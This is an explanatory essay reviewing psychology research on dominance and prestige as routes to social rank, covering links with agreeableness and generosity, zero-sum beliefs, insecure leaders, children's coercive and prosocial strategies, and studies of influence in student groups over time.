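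Studies have found at most a weak link between seeking prestige and being nice. Suessenbach and colleagues predicted a positive link before collecting their data, but found a correlation of only .12, too small to rule out chance. Cheng and colleagues found .27. They had expected only a weak link, because followers need to please the expert more than the expert needs to please them. An expert who agrees with everyone is also not much use to someone who wants to learn.

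Part of the conflict disappears when the three motives are separated. People who want prestige also tend to want dominance, and wanting dominance goes with being disagreeable. Suessenbach and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that compares people who want prestige to different degrees but want dominance and leadership equally. In that comparison, prestige went with agreeableness at .21, leadership at .29 and dominance at −.56. These figures can be combined to recover the original correlation:

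.21 + (.39 × −.56) + (.44 × .29) = .21 − .22 + .13 = .12

The .21 is the prestige motive's own part. Wanting prestige correlates .39 with wanting dominance, so the second part is the disagreeableness that tends to come with the dominance motive. Wanting prestige also correlates .44 with wanting leadership, which adds some agreeableness back. The dominance part happens to be just large enough to cancel the prestige part.

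Both .12 and .21 are correct, but they apply to different situations. If a company knows only that a new hire badly wants admiration, .12 is the better guide to how pleasant she will be. If it is choosing between two people who are equally keen to dominate and to lead, .21 is better. Neither figure describes how motives combine in one person. For example, two violinists may want applause equally, but one may also enjoy humiliating other players.

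The choice of personality questionnaire matters too. Tackett and colleagues gave the teenagers two, and agreeableness correlated with the prestige motive at .20 on one and .05 on the other. When mothers rated their children on both the motive and the trait, the correlation was .30, but this may be inflated because a mother who thinks well of her child may rate the child favorably on everything. Among the young adults, the correlation was only .10. These results suggest that people who want prestige are slightly more agreeable than average, but that the difference would be hard to notice in everyday life.

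### Helping and giving

Agreeableness is a self-description, so what people do for others is more informative. Suessenbach and colleagues first measured helping with another questionnaire. People who wanted prestige reported a little more helping than others (.19), and people who wanted leadership reported more still (.32). Wanting dominance was unrelated to helping (.04). When the researchers held the other motives constant, the figure for leadership was .36, wanting dominance went with less helping (−.17), and the figure for prestige fell to .09, which could be due to chance. So people who want prestige seem to report more helping mostly because they also want leadership.

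In a combined sample of 939 people, those who wanted prestige more also said they cared more about all five kinds of moral issue on a standard questionnaire: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and purity (correlations of .10 to .25). People who wanted dominance more said they cared slightly less about harm (−.18) and fairness (−.10) but slightly more about loyalty, authority and purity.

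The researchers then tested behaviour with real money. In a dictator game, one player splits a sum and the other has to accept the split. Each of 250 British participants first divided £3 with a stranger. They then played twice as the receiver and got nothing both times, before dividing another £3 with somebody new. There were no other players. The researchers had set both payments to zero to see whether people who wanted dominance would respond by giving less to the next person.

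Participants gave away £1.06 on average in the first round and 73p in the final round, after two rejections. People with a stronger dominance motive gave less in the final round (−.17), about 14p less for someone one standard deviation (a typical distance) above the average. That is a small difference in money for a fairly large difference in motive. The link in the first round was a little weaker (−.13) and could be due to chance. The researchers predicted that the rejections would make people who wanted dominance give especially little, but the link differed too little between rounds to support that.

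Prestige had no reliable effect on giving, possibly because the game was anonymous and generous players would have earned no admiration.

In the next study, therefore, people could donate publicly. At the end of a survey, 550 British employees could give some of their £1.20 payment to charity. They saw a list of the top 15 donors, with names and locations, and could add their own details if they gave. The researchers had invented the list and updated it every few seconds so that participants would think they could compete for a place. Everyone received their full payment afterwards, and none of it went to charity.

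The prestige motive was practically unrelated to the amount people gave (.03), even though the public list should have been a good opportunity for anyone who wanted to look generous. An exploratory analysis found that people who wanted prestige were more likely to give something. Only 138 people gave, so there was little chance of detecting differences in how much donors gave. The researchers had planned a second version without the list, to test whether the audience mattered, but they never ran it because the first version used up their budget without showing a clear effect.

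Suessenbach and colleagues suggest that people who want admiration do just enough good to feel moral and then stop. That would fit a small donation, but there is little evidence for it. A list of strangers at the end of an online survey may also have been too trivial to appeal to anyone's vanity, and the same people might behave quite differently at a charity auction attended by their colleagues. The studies do show that wanting to be admired does not reliably predict how much someone will give when giving has a cost.

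### Teenagers and young adults

Tackett and colleagues examined whether these patterns begin before adulthood. They wrote down in advance how they expected each motive to relate to 24 traits, and for each motive 21 of the 24 results went in the predicted direction. The results for teenagers and young adults were very similar. For example, dominance correlated with extraversion at .54 among the teenagers and .58 among the young adults, and prestige correlated with it at .31 and .33.

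The main difficulty with Tackett's study is its questionnaire, the Achievement Motivation Scale, whose dominance items are about having authority and being a good leader. The teenagers who scored high on "dominance" were very extraverted, fairly conscientious and less neurotic than average. Among Suessenbach's adults, wanting leadership went with similar traits, correlating .52 with extraversion, .37 with conscientiousness and −.41 with neuroticism. Adults who wanted to coerce people were only mildly extraverted and no more conscientious than anyone else. Tackett's study is therefore better evidence about teenagers who want to be in charge than about teenagers who want others to fear them.

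The authority items don't explain everything, because the same teenagers also scored higher on a scale of domineering and self-centred traits. The article gives this correlation as .38 in one place and .22 in another.

The evidence on empathy has similar problems. Teenagers who wanted prestige were less likely to lack empathy, but Tackett and colleagues report this correlation as both −.30 and −.18. They also report the correlation between wanting prestige and concern about other people's feelings as both .27 and .10. Among the young adults, the correlation between prestige and lack of empathy was −.14. The direction is consistent, so people who want prestige probably have modestly more empathy, but the size of the link is uncertain.

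In statistical tests, the items also did not divide cleanly into dominance and prestige in either age group. Mothers and teenagers agreed only moderately about how much the teenager wanted dominance (.40), and less about prestige (.20). Wanting admiration may be easier to hide, or mothers may have few chances to see it.

### Strength, sex and testosterone

Physical strength helps people frighten others, but few of these studies measured it. Cheng and colleagues cite research among the Tsimane', a small-scale society in the Amazon, where men whom their peers ranked as dominant tended to be physically larger. Prestige went with hunting ability, generosity and having many allies. These results fit the theory and come from a setting very unlike a university. But researchers measured each kind of rank with a single question, such as who the important people are, and people could also name men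 they feared in answer to that question.

Men generally want dominance more than women do. Among Suessenbach's 400 adults, the gap was a little over half a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman about 65 times in 100. The figure was about 56 times in 100 among the 550 British employees, and 278 American employees showed no significant difference. Men did not want leadership more than women did in either group of employees.

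The traits that went with each motive were much the same for both sexes, so a woman who wants to dominate others is likely to resemble a man who does, even if fewer women do. It is less clear whether women and men get the same reputation for the same behaviour, since the team study included only men.

The evidence on testosterone is even thinner. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which dominance and prestige related differently to people's normal testosterone levels. Suessenbach and colleagues point to experiments suggesting that the hormone can increase both aggressive and cooperative behaviour, perhaps because it makes people want rank by whatever means suits the situation. They predict that extra testosterone would make someone who wants dominance more coercive and someone who wants prestige more eager to impress. None of their studies tests this, and testosterone levels are currently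 a poor guide to which route a person prefers.

### Do more able people lean towards prestige?

Able people are more likely to have prestige, but there is little evidence that ability makes people prefer it, and no good evidence that able people avoid dominance.

The most direct figures come from the 191 students, whose grades correlated at .24 with prestige and .08 with dominance. This means that about 58 of every 100 students with above-average grades also had above-average prestige, and about 53 had above-average dominance. The difference between the two correlations is small enough to be chance. The students also reported their own grades, and students who exaggerate their grades may also exaggerate how much people admire them.

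Weaker students were not more dominant than stronger ones, which counts against the idea that people turn to coercion because they lack the ability to earn respect. But everyone in the sample had got into university, so the study can't show what happens across the full range of ability, and grades depend on effort as well as intelligence.

According to Tackett and colleagues, the athletes in the 2010 study saw their prestigious teammates as more intellectual and as better people to ask for advice. The athletes agreed fairly well about who was intellectually able. However, the same men rated both prestige and intellect, so admiration for a great striker may have made him seem cleverer than he was. None of these studies reports an intelligence test, which would have avoided that problem.

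The abilities that bring prestige also depend on the group. Openness to experience, which includes curiosity and creativity, went with prestige among the students (.43) but not among the athletes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that students admire these qualities more than sports teams do. Some abilities, such as strength and a talent for finding people's weaknesses, could make someone better at dominance.

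The closest evidence on what able people want concerns ambition. People who wanted prestige also wanted to achieve things and improve their skills (.53), as did people who wanted leadership (.55). The link was weaker for dominance (.24), and it disappeared when the researchers held the other motives constant. This suggests that people who want prestige are more willing to do the work needed to become good at something. But people who want to be skilled don't always become so, and Suessenbach and colleagues suspect that people who mainly want admiration will learn a skill only until they appear to have it. An amateur pianist with that motive might practise three showpieces to impress her guests but never learn to read music properly.

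## What makes a person turn to one route rather than the other?

Some people are more inclined than others to coerce in any setting, but circumstances affect whether they do it. In experiments, people who like being in charge mostly lead fairly until they might lose their position. People who believe that one person can rise in rank only if another falls are also more willing to use dominance.

### Seeing rank as scarce

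A zero-sum belief is the belief that one side can gain only what another side loses. A poker game between friends really is zero-sum, since every pound one player wins comes from another player. Teaching a friend to make bread isn't zero-sum, because the teacher still knows how to make it afterwards.

In *Is Status a Zero-Sum Game?*, Andrews-Fearon and Davidai (2022) asked why people so often seek rank through intimidation despite its serious potential drawbacks. Researchers measure zero-sum beliefs about status by asking people how far they agree that when one person's status goes up, someone else's goes down. Across 10 studies with 3,372 people in total, Andrews-Fearon and Davidai found that these beliefs increased people's preference for dominance but not for prestige. They replicated the result in a large preregistered study, so it is less likely to be a fluke than most findings in this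 area.

Suppose Maya and Tom are junior lawyers at the same firm, and Tom asks Maya for help with a difficult case. If Maya thinks there is enough respect for both of them, helping takes an evening and may earn her a reputation for knowing the law. If she thinks Tom can gain respect only if she loses it, she will see helping him as a loss, and she will see a gain in anything that makes him look bad or leaves him too nervous to speak in meetings.

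It is less obvious why people with zero-sum beliefs don't give up on prestige. One likely reason is that being the best is still worthwhile in a zero-sum contest. A pianist who thinks there is room for only one star has every reason to practise, but she loses a reason to teach other pianists. If so, zero-sum beliefs could leave people just as keen to be admired for their skill but less willing to share it, and a general question about wanting prestige would miss the change.

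Zero-sum beliefs about rank are partly correct. In a ranking of ten people, nobody can move from fifth place to fourth unless someone else drops, and when two candidates compete for one partnership at a firm, only one can get it. But all the members of a surgical team can come to respect one another more over the years. Maya could easily make the mistake of thinking that her colleagues' respect is limited in the same way as the partnership.

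These studies measured which strategies people preferred or were willing to use. Telling a researcher that one would intimidate a rival is much easier than doing it, especially if the rival might retaliate or complain to the boss.

### Where zero-sum beliefs come from

Zero-sum beliefs are partly a stable habit of mind. Andrews Fearon's doctoral thesis, *Zero-Sum Mindset & Its Discontents*, studied people who see relationships in general as contests that someone has to lose. They tended to think this way across many situations and over time. They trusted and cooperated less and were more drawn to dominance and aggression. The research covered more than 10,000 people in six countries, and Gates Cambridge's *What does it mean to see the world as a zero-sum competition?* lists India and Pakistan among them. Much of the other research on dominance relies on British and American participants.

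Circumstances also change these beliefs. In a review of the research, *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, Davidai and Tepper (2023) concluded that people are more likely to see a situation as zero-sum when they feel threatened, when something seems scarce, or when they have little chance to think. For instance, negotiators who expect a competitive opponent are more likely to assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them.

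Davidai and Tepper cite evidence that working under an assertive leader, rather than an approachable one, also makes people see success as more zero-sum. Employees may watch whoever is in charge to learn how people get ahead. A domineering manager could therefore make deputies domineering without telling them to be, although this evidence concerns assertive leaders rather than coercive ones.

Performance reviews that compare employees with their coworkers may also matter, since Chun, Sherf and Slepian (2023) connect them with zero-sum beliefs. But they also point out that employees can use the comparison to find strong performers and learn from them, which is how prestige is thought to begin. The same sales ranking might lead one person to ask the top seller for advice and another to hide leads from him.

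The specific beliefs seem easier to change than the general outlook. Davidai and Tepper describe a finding that men who perceived discrimination against men became more convinced that women gain at men's expense, but no more convinced that society in general is zero-sum. Similarly, a few years in a ruthless sales office might persuade someone that people have to fight for promotions, but not change how she treats her neighbours.

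### Leaders who might lose their position

Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, tested what leaders do when their own interests conflict with the group's. Most leaders in most situations did what was good for the group. The exceptions were leaders who scored high on the desire for dominance and whose position was insecure. They withheld useful information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member and kept a capable member from influencing the group's task. Leaders with little desire for dominance did none of this, even when their position was insecure.

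A talented subordinate is useful to a leader whose position is safe, because the group does better and the leader gets some of the credit. If the leader could be replaced, though, that subordinate is the obvious replacement. In one experiment that Maner describes, dominance-oriented leaders chose to work with an incompetent group member and shut out a talented one, but they put the group first when they knew that their power was safe.

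The selfish behaviour also disappeared when the group competed against a rival group. A leader who sidelines the best member then risks losing to the rival, so the leader's interests are closer to the group's.

These results are hard to explain by traits or circumstances alone, since leaders who wanted dominance behaved well when they were secure, and insecurity had little effect on leaders who didn't want it. The desire for dominance is better understood as a readiness to put one's own power first when it is threatened. A company could employ such a leader for years and see nothing wrong until a reorganisation threatened their position.

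Maner and Mead used items from the Achievement Motivation Scale, so the leaders who hoarded information may have been people who love being in charge but have no particular wish to frighten anyone. Their behavior was not intimidation either, since a leader can keep a clever colleague out of a meeting without the colleague ever feeling afraid.

Follow-up experiments support the general idea. *On keeping your enemies close* (Mead and Maner, 2012) reports three experiments in which dominant leaders wanted to be near a group member who threatened their power, but not near one who posed no threat. They seemed to want to keep an eye on the rival. In other work that Maner reviews, dominance-oriented leaders kept their subordinates apart to prevent alliances, while prestige-oriented leaders encouraged them to get along.

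However, Maner took part in all of these experiments, so they are not independent replications. This matters because psychologists have failed to reproduce many laboratory findings from around 2010. The follow-ups also tested new predictions instead of repeating the original experiment. Dominant leaders pushed a talented rival away in the 2010 experiments but kept a threatening one close in the 2012 experiments. Both are sensible ways to deal with a rival, but a theory that can explain either needs to predict when leaders will do each. An independent team could provide stronger evidence by repeating the 2010 experiments with a large sample and direct questions about coercion in the questionnaire.

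### Powerful people who feel incompetent

A leader can also feel threatened when nobody is trying to take their job. Fast and Chen (2009), in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, proposed that powerful people become aggressive when they feel they aren't good enough for their role. A head of department who doesn't understand the budget might snap at the accountant who explains it to him.

Fast and Chen tested this in four studies. Two measured how much power people had at work, one asked participants to recall a time when they had held a certain role, and one assigned power in the laboratory. In each study, power was associated with more aggression among people who felt incompetent. Because the result held across three methods, it probably doesn't depend on any one of them. But all four studies come from the same article, so they don't replace a replication by other researchers.

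In two of the studies, Fast and Chen boosted some participants' sense of self-worth, and the aggression disappeared. They concluded that powerful people lash out to protect their self-image.

Maner interprets the work a little differently, citing it as evidence that people often turn to dominance when they feel they lack the skill to hold their rank in other ways. The self-worth result fits this explanation less well. Feeling better about himself doesn't help the head of department read a budget, so if he were using aggression to make up for his lack of skill, he should still need it. Both explanations could be right if the boost to self-worth also made people feel more capable.

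Aggression is not always a good way to get deference either. The accountant may stop correcting the head of department, which would be something of a gain for him, or she may resign and tell everyone why.

Feeling incompetent is also different from being incompetent. An excellent surgeon who has just become a hospital director may feel lost for a year, while a bad manager may feel very capable. This may be why the students with lower grades in Cheng's research were no more dominant than the others. Grades measure how well students did, whereas Fast and Chen's results concern how able people feel, and only among people who have power.

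### Children who use both routes

People can use both routes. The psychologist Patricia Hawley, who studies how children get things that several of them want, distinguishes coercive strategies, which are direct and hostile, from prosocial ones, which are indirect and cooperative. A boy who wants a tricycle can push the rider off, but he can also offer to pull her around the yard in a wagon and then ask for a turn.

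Hawley, Little and Pasupathi, in *Winning friends and influencing peers*, asked 719 children in grades 3 to 6 how much they used each kind of strategy and divided them into five types:

| Type | Coercive strategies | Prosocial strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive controllers | High | Not high |
| Prosocial controllers | Not high | High |
| Bistrategic controllers | High | High |
| Noncontrollers | Low | Low |
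| Typicals | Around average | Around average |

The bistrategic children matter most here because there would be hardly any of them if using one strategy ruled out the other. But they aren't necessarily a special kind of child. If "high" meant the top third and the two strategies were unrelated, a third of the highly coercive children would also be highly prosocial by chance. That is one child in nine, or about 80 of the 719.

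Bistrategic children tend to get what they want, and their classmates often see them as popular. But they also bully more than other children, and many classmates react badly to them.

Some of the questions researchers use to identify these children measure a strategy and its success together. For example, a child might have to say how often she gets her way by threatening others. A girl who threatens everyone but never gets her way would answer "never", and the researchers would not count her as coercive. The questions therefore make coercion look more successful than it is.

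Prosocial control also differs somewhat from prestige. The boy with the wagon may get the tricycle without anyone admiring him or wanting to learn from him. Hawley's work shows that children combine threats with help, but this doesn't quite show that they are both feared and respected.

Children also change their behaviour over time. In *Preschoolers' Bistrategic Resource Control, Reconciliation, and Peer Regard*, Roseth, Pellegrini and colleagues followed 88 preschoolers for a school year and found that they used coercion most at the start. This is probably because the children didn't yet know who would give way to whom, and had less need for coercion once they did.

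This is good evidence that coercion depends on circumstances, but it doesn't rule out stable differences between children. If three children grab toys 10, 6 and 2 times a week in September and 5, 3 and 1 times a week in May, the average halves from 6 to 3, but each child keeps the same rank.

### Do people use the route that suits them?

According to the calibration argument, people tend towards the route that their abilities make worthwhile. Threats work only for someone who can carry them out, and showing off knowledge works only for someone who has it. Natural selection would therefore favour people who could judge their own strengths and act accordingly over people who always fought or always tried to impress.

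A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that high rank is worth 10 points. A threat succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the person loses 6 points through injury or retaliation. Building up a skill costs 2 points of effort whether or not it pays off, and it brings high rank with probability q. The average payoffs are:

Dominance: 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

Prestige: 10q − 2

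For a man with an even chance of earning respect (q = 0.5), prestige is worth 3 points. If he is large and has good allies, his threats might succeed 70 per cent of the time, making dominance worth 5.2 points. If he is small and friendless, they might succeed 30 per cent of the time, and he would lose 1.2 points on average by trying dominance. The large man therefore does better with dominance, and the small man with prestige.

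If the large man also had a real talent that raised his chance of earning respect to 90 per cent, prestige would be worth 7 points to him, and he should stop threatening people even though he is as strong as before. His threats would have to succeed more than 81 per cent of the time to be the better choice. So it doesn't follow from the argument that strong people will always be dominant. Their choice depends on how much better they are at frightening people than at impressing them.

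The payoffs also depend on the group. If its members join together to punish bullies, someone whose threat fails loses more than 6 points. According to *Rebels with a cause*, people become more willing to accept dominant leaders when the economy is uncertain or their group is competing with another, so dominance might succeed in a crisis even if it fails in calmer times. People also act on what they believe the payoffs to be. Someone with zero-sum beliefs will count a rival's success as her own loss, which makes any strategy that helps other people look worse to her than it is.

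The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Maner lists physical strength, skill and group norms as things that might lead people to favour one route, but leaves their effects to future research. Hawley's *Social dominance and prosocial and coercive strategies of resource control in preschoolers* fits the argument loosely. Among 30 children aged 3 to 6, the older and more outgoing were more socially dominant, which Hawley defines as being successful at getting resources by either prosocial or coercive strategies. But older children are both stronger and more persuasive, so we can't tell from their age which ability helped them.

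The Tsimane' finding mentioned earlier, that peers saw larger men as dominant, has the same problem. Large men may have learned that threats work for them, which would be calibration. But some men may have been born with a tendency to be both large and aggressive, and would keep making threats even if the threats stopped working.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study people whose abilities change. A footballer who intimidates his teammates might injure his knee and never regain his strength. If he had been calibrating his behaviour to his abilities, he should become less threatening and perhaps start to share what he knows about the game. If he has a fixed trait, he should keep trying to intimidate people and fail more often. Researchers would have to count his attempts, because his frightening reputation would probably fade either way.

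Researchers could also compare the same person in different groups. A woman might be the best player in her chess club and the worst singer in her choir. If the calibration argument is right, she should teach openings at the club and be more tempted to bully people at the choir, provided she has some way to frighten them. A fixed trait would make her behave in much the same way at both. An experiment could train randomly chosen newcomers in a skill that their group values and then record whether they threaten people less than untrained newcomers do.

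A negative result would not rule out the possibility that people calibrate their behaviour as children and then keep the same habits for life. A boy who was the tallest in his class at nine could learn that pushing works and still be pushing at forty, when most of his colleagues are taller than he is. In that case, his height at nine should predict his adult behaviour better than his adult height does.

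## Do both routes win influence in groups, and does it last?

New groups quickly come to see both dominant and prestigious people as influential, but neither quality has much effect on what the group decides. Prestige stays correlated with rank for months. Dominance often stops being correlated with rank within weeks, although most of the evidence comes from students who could do little to hurt one another.

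### Lost on the Moon

Cheng and colleagues published one of the main tests in 2013. They put 191 students at the University of British Columbia into 36 groups of four to six strangers, half of them all male and half all female. Each student first worked alone on Lost on the Moon, an exercise about surviving a crash landing on the moon. They ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks, signal flares and a heating unit, by how much each would help the crew survive. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a single ranking, with nobody officially in charge. Every member would earn $5 if the group scored well.

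Afterwards, the students privately rated one another's dominance, prestige and influence. The influence questions were about who led the task, who had high status and who got the others' attention. Two research assistants, who didn't know the students or the researchers' predictions, watched videos of the discussions and gave their own ratings.

The results could have supported either of the two older views of rank. If people gain influence only by being competent, dominant people should have no more influence than less dominant people with the same prestige. If people gain influence only through threats, prestige should make no difference to how much they have.

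### Who changed the group's ranking?

People can be wrong about who swayed a decision. The researchers therefore also compared each student's private ranking with the one the group agreed on. For each item, they took the difference between the two places, ignoring whether it was up or down. They added up the differences and put a minus sign in front:

influence = −(|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + … + |p₁₅ − g₁₅|)

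Here p₁ is the rank the student privately gave the first item, and g₁ is the rank the group gave it. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means more influence, and the highest possible score is 0.

Suppose that three students rank only three items:

| Item | Group's ranking | Lena | Priya | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen tanks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Signal flares | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Heating unit | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
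| **Influence score** | | **0** | **−2** | **−4** |

Sam's score is −(|3 − 1| + |2 − 2| + |1 − 3|) = −(2 + 0 + 2) = −4. The group's final ranking matched Lena's exactly, so she gets the highest possible score.

On the real task, the average score was about −38, so a typical student's private ranking differed from the group's by about two and a half places per item. Someone who ranked the 15 items at random would score about −75 on average.

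The next table shows how dominance and prestige, as rated by the other group members, correlated with each measure of influence and with being liked. Correlations in italics are small enough that they could be due to chance.

| Measure | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by group members | .68 | .57 |
| Influence, rated by research assistants | .57 | .38 |
| Influence on the group's ranking | .17 | .17 |
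| Liking, rated by group members | *−.06* | .73 |
| Making friends and allies, rated by research assistants | −.18 | .38 |

Dominance and prestige were each associated with influence even when the researchers accounted for the other, so neither of the older views can fully explain influence. More dominant members seemed more influential in 35 of the 36 groups, and more prestigious members did in 31.

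### Why looking influential is different from being influential

The correlations with the group's ranking are much weaker than the others. If scores follow a bell curve, about 74 of every 100 students with above-average dominance also had above-average influence as judged by their group. Only about 55 of every 100 had above-average influence on the ranking, and chance would give 50. For prestige, the figures are 69 and 55.

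Using the same raters for everything probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it. The research assistants rated influence separately, and their ratings still correlated at .57 with dominance and .38 with prestige.

The assistants and the students could also both have mistaken talking for persuading. Students' ratings of one another's influence correlated at only .22 with actual influence on the ranking. Sam, for example, might have chaired the discussion and decided when to move on to the next item, but lost every argument. Everyone would remember him as the leader. He would have influenced how the group worked, which the formula doesn't measure, but had little influence on what it decided.

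The formula is also flawed, because people can score well without persuading anyone. If all three students had started with Lena's ranking, they would all have scored 0. The researchers partly dealt with this in a further analysis by comparing people only with members of their own group. But a silent student with conventional opinions would still score well, because the group would probably end up near her ranking anyway.

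A better measure would start from the average of the private rankings and check whose ranking the group moved towards. In the example, the average puts oxygen first, the heating unit second and the flares last, which is Priya's order. The group instead put the flares second and the heating unit last. Only Lena had ranked the flares above the heating unit, so somebody probably argued for her view.

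Random error in the scores would make the correlations of .17 too low, and with this many students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about .02 and .31. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the effect is also small because people don't like to overturn a judgement they have already made. Even a very persuasive student may not change the others' minds much in 20 minutes.

In the further analysis, a student who was one point above the group's average for dominance had a private ranking about four places closer to the group's, added up over all 15 items. The difference was about the same for one extra point of prestige. Both differences are modest, since the average distance was 38 places. Together, dominance and prestige explained 84 per cent of the differences in how influential students seemed, but only 12 per cent of the differences in their influence on the ranking.

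The students rated one another after the task, so it is also unclear whether seeming admirable or intimidating led to influence or resulted from it. A student who won an early argument about the oxygen tanks might have seemed more admirable or more intimidating afterward.

### Liking and attention

Prestigious students were much better liked than dominant ones, but this doesn't seem to explain why prestigious students had influence. Liking had almost no correlation with influence on the ranking (.02), and prestige was still linked to influence when the researchers compared equally liked students.

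Students whom others both feared and admired had no reliable influence beyond what the two separate effects would predict, though a small bonus would have been hard to detect with this number of groups.

In a second study, Cheng and colleagues tested whether dominant and prestigious people attract more attention. They used an eye tracker to record where 59 other students looked while watching six 20-second clips of three people from one of the moon groups. The viewers had to imagine being in the room and think about whom they would like to work with. Afterwards, they rated the three people.

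Over two minutes of video, viewers looked at a person about 1.6 seconds longer for each extra point of dominance and about 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige. These figures account for who was talking and where people sat, both of which mattered more. Viewers looked about 6 seconds longer at people sitting in the middle, and about 5 seconds longer at people who talked for an extra tenth of the time.

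Viewers judged people who talked more to be much more dominant (.68) and somewhat more prestigious (.35). The researchers argue that talking is one way both kinds of people gain attention, so removing its effect makes the two routes look weaker than they are. This is reasonable, but attention is an uncertain sign of rank, since people also look at someone who spills a drink. The viewers also saw only 12 people in total, whom the researchers chose because they differed sharply in dominance and prestige.

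### Was anyone afraid?

The students in the moon groups had just met and had no obvious way to harm one another. Their average dominance score was only 2.34 out of 7. Dominance also correlated at .69 with a measure of being assertive, self-confident and not timid. The research assistants rated dominance with a single question about how "bossy and pushy" each student was.

Cheng and colleagues see the setting as a hard test for dominance, because it was associated with influence even among students who had little reason to fear one another. I think it more likely that most of the "dominant" students were simply forceful, and that the study provides little evidence about coercion.

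Some psychologists have argued that forceful people gain influence because others mistake their confidence for competence. If that were the main reason, dominant students should also have had more prestige, but the correlation between dominance and prestige was .01. This counts against the argument but doesn't rule it out, because a group could think that Sam probably knows about space and follow his advice without admiring him in general.

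### Sixteen weeks in a project group

*On the dynamics of social hierarchy* (Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) tested whether influence lasts by following 263 students at a North American university for a 16-week semester. The students worked in 66 randomly assigned mixed-sex groups of three to five people. Each group spent four hours a week on a project worth 30 per cent of the course grade, so its members had good reason to care how it was run. They rated one another's dominance, prestige and rank in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16.

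In week 2, both routes went with rank. After the researchers had removed the overlap between the ratings, the correlation with rank was .32 for prestige and .20 for dominance. They then tested whether changes in dominance or prestige led to later changes in rank. Leaving out random changes, their estimates for rank work like this:

speed of change in rank = −0.66 × rank + 0.12 × dominance + 0.33 × prestige

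Each quantity on the right is how many points a student is above his or her own usual level. Suppose a student, Nadia, fixes the group's broken spreadsheet, and her prestige rises one point above its usual level. If her dominance and rank are still at their usual levels, her rank starts to climb at a rate of 0.33. If her dominance had risen by one point instead, her rank would start to climb at a rate of 0.12. The −0.66 means extra rank fades unless something keeps it up.

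The effect of prestige was reliably above zero, with a plausible range of .05 to .66. The range for dominance was −.09 to .38, which includes zero. Averaged over the whole semester, prestige was also strongly correlated with rank (.78), while the correlation between dominance and rank was −.02.

Rank also increased prestige, and this effect (1.10) was larger than the effect of prestige on rank. Once Nadia starts leading the group, the others may begin to see her as talented partly because she is leading, which fits the idea of prestige cues. A correlation between prestige and rank at a single point in time can therefore make prestige look like a stronger cause of rank than it is.

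By the end, prestige and rank were almost impossible to tell apart statistically. Rank in these groups may really have depended on respect, or students may have stopped distinguishing questions about whose talents the group recognised from questions about who had high status.

Dominance had no clear long-term benefit, even though the rank ratings should, if anything, have favoured it. Half of the questions were about being assertive, self-confident and not timid, qualities that forceful people tend to have.

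### Can dominant people keep their rank?

By contrast, McClanahan, Maner and Cheng (2022) concluded in *Two Ways to Stay at the Top* that people can use either route to keep rank as well as to gain it. Cheng worked on both studies, so the differing conclusions do not come from rival research groups.

Differences in design could explain the disagreement, but the two conclusions may not conflict much. Redhead and colleagues call their long-term result for dominance inconclusive, though they also say that only prestige is effective for maintaining rank. The plausible range for dominance, −.09 to .38, includes effects larger than the .33 they estimated for prestige, so it doesn't show that dominance stops working. If the two estimates are roughly independent, prestige's advantage over dominance could plausibly be anywhere from about −.17 to .59, so it isn't clear that prestige did better.

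Dominance ratings also contained more measurement error than ratings of prestige or rank, and such error can hide a real effect.

"Keeping rank" can also mean two things. A student who is intimidating and in charge all semester has kept his rank, but because neither his dominance nor his rank changes, he adds nothing to an analysis of whether a change in one leads to a change in the other. He would count only in the comparison of average levels, where the plausible range was very wide, from −.48 to .31. Researchers studying the same groups could therefore get different answers depending on whether they ask if feared people are still in charge at the end or if becoming more feared raises a person's rank.

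The setting should matter too. Chen Zeng and colleagues list several things that limit dominance in humans, including chances to leave unequal groups, language, and weapons that make even a strong person vulnerable. Students in a project group can't easily leave, but they can talk to each other. If one student barks orders, the other three may have started a group chat without him by week 6.

This kind of joint resistance is called leveling, and Redhead and colleagues think it could explain why dominance wins influence only at first. People who have just met may not trust one another enough to complain about a third person. But the researchers didn't measure gossip or alliances, so this explanation is still a guess.

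They expect dominance to last longer where group members have a harder time reining in a dominant person, or where people want a tough leader. A boss who controls pay can punish people who complain. Members of a large, divided group may each suffer only a little from a bully and decide that resisting isn't worth the trouble. Competition with another group may also help an aggressive leader. A class project lacks these features, so it is a poor guide to how long someone like Henry Ford II could stay in charge.

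### Narcissists who rise and fall

If dominance brings early influence that fades, narcissists should become leaders easily but struggle to keep the role. In *The Leader Ship was destined to sink*, Ong, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested this with 96 students on a 12-week psychology course. The students filled in a narcissism questionnaire, choosing one statement from each pair, such as "I am an extraordinary person" or "I am much like everybody else". They then worked in 22 groups without appointed leaders on seven five-minute tasks, such as naming American states or solving number puzzles. The best three groups won cash prizes.

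Students rated their group members' leadership, dominance and prestige after four of the tasks. The table shows how the scores correlated each time:

| Week | Narcissism and leadership | Dominance and leadership | Prestige and leadership | Dominance and prestige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .20 | .46 | .64 | .53 |
| 4 | .11 | .48 | .67 | .27 |
| 7 | −.05 | −.14 | .58 | −.05 |
| 10 | −.07 | .12 | .66 | −.15 |

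Dominance was associated with leadership in weeks 2 and 4 but not later, while prestige was associated with it throughout. Redhead and colleagues expected a similar pattern in a different set of groups.

The last column may help explain the change. After a single five-minute task, students tended to give the same people high scores for both dominance and prestige. Someone who shouts out the names of twenty states may seem both intimidating and clever. By week 7, the group has seen whether that person is any good at number puzzles, and people who score high on dominance no longer tend to score high on prestige too.

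Ong and colleagues give a similar explanation for narcissists. They suggest that narcissists seem prestigious at first because they are confident and charming and nobody can yet check their boasts. Later, other group members notice that the boasts were empty and that their dominance is unpleasant.

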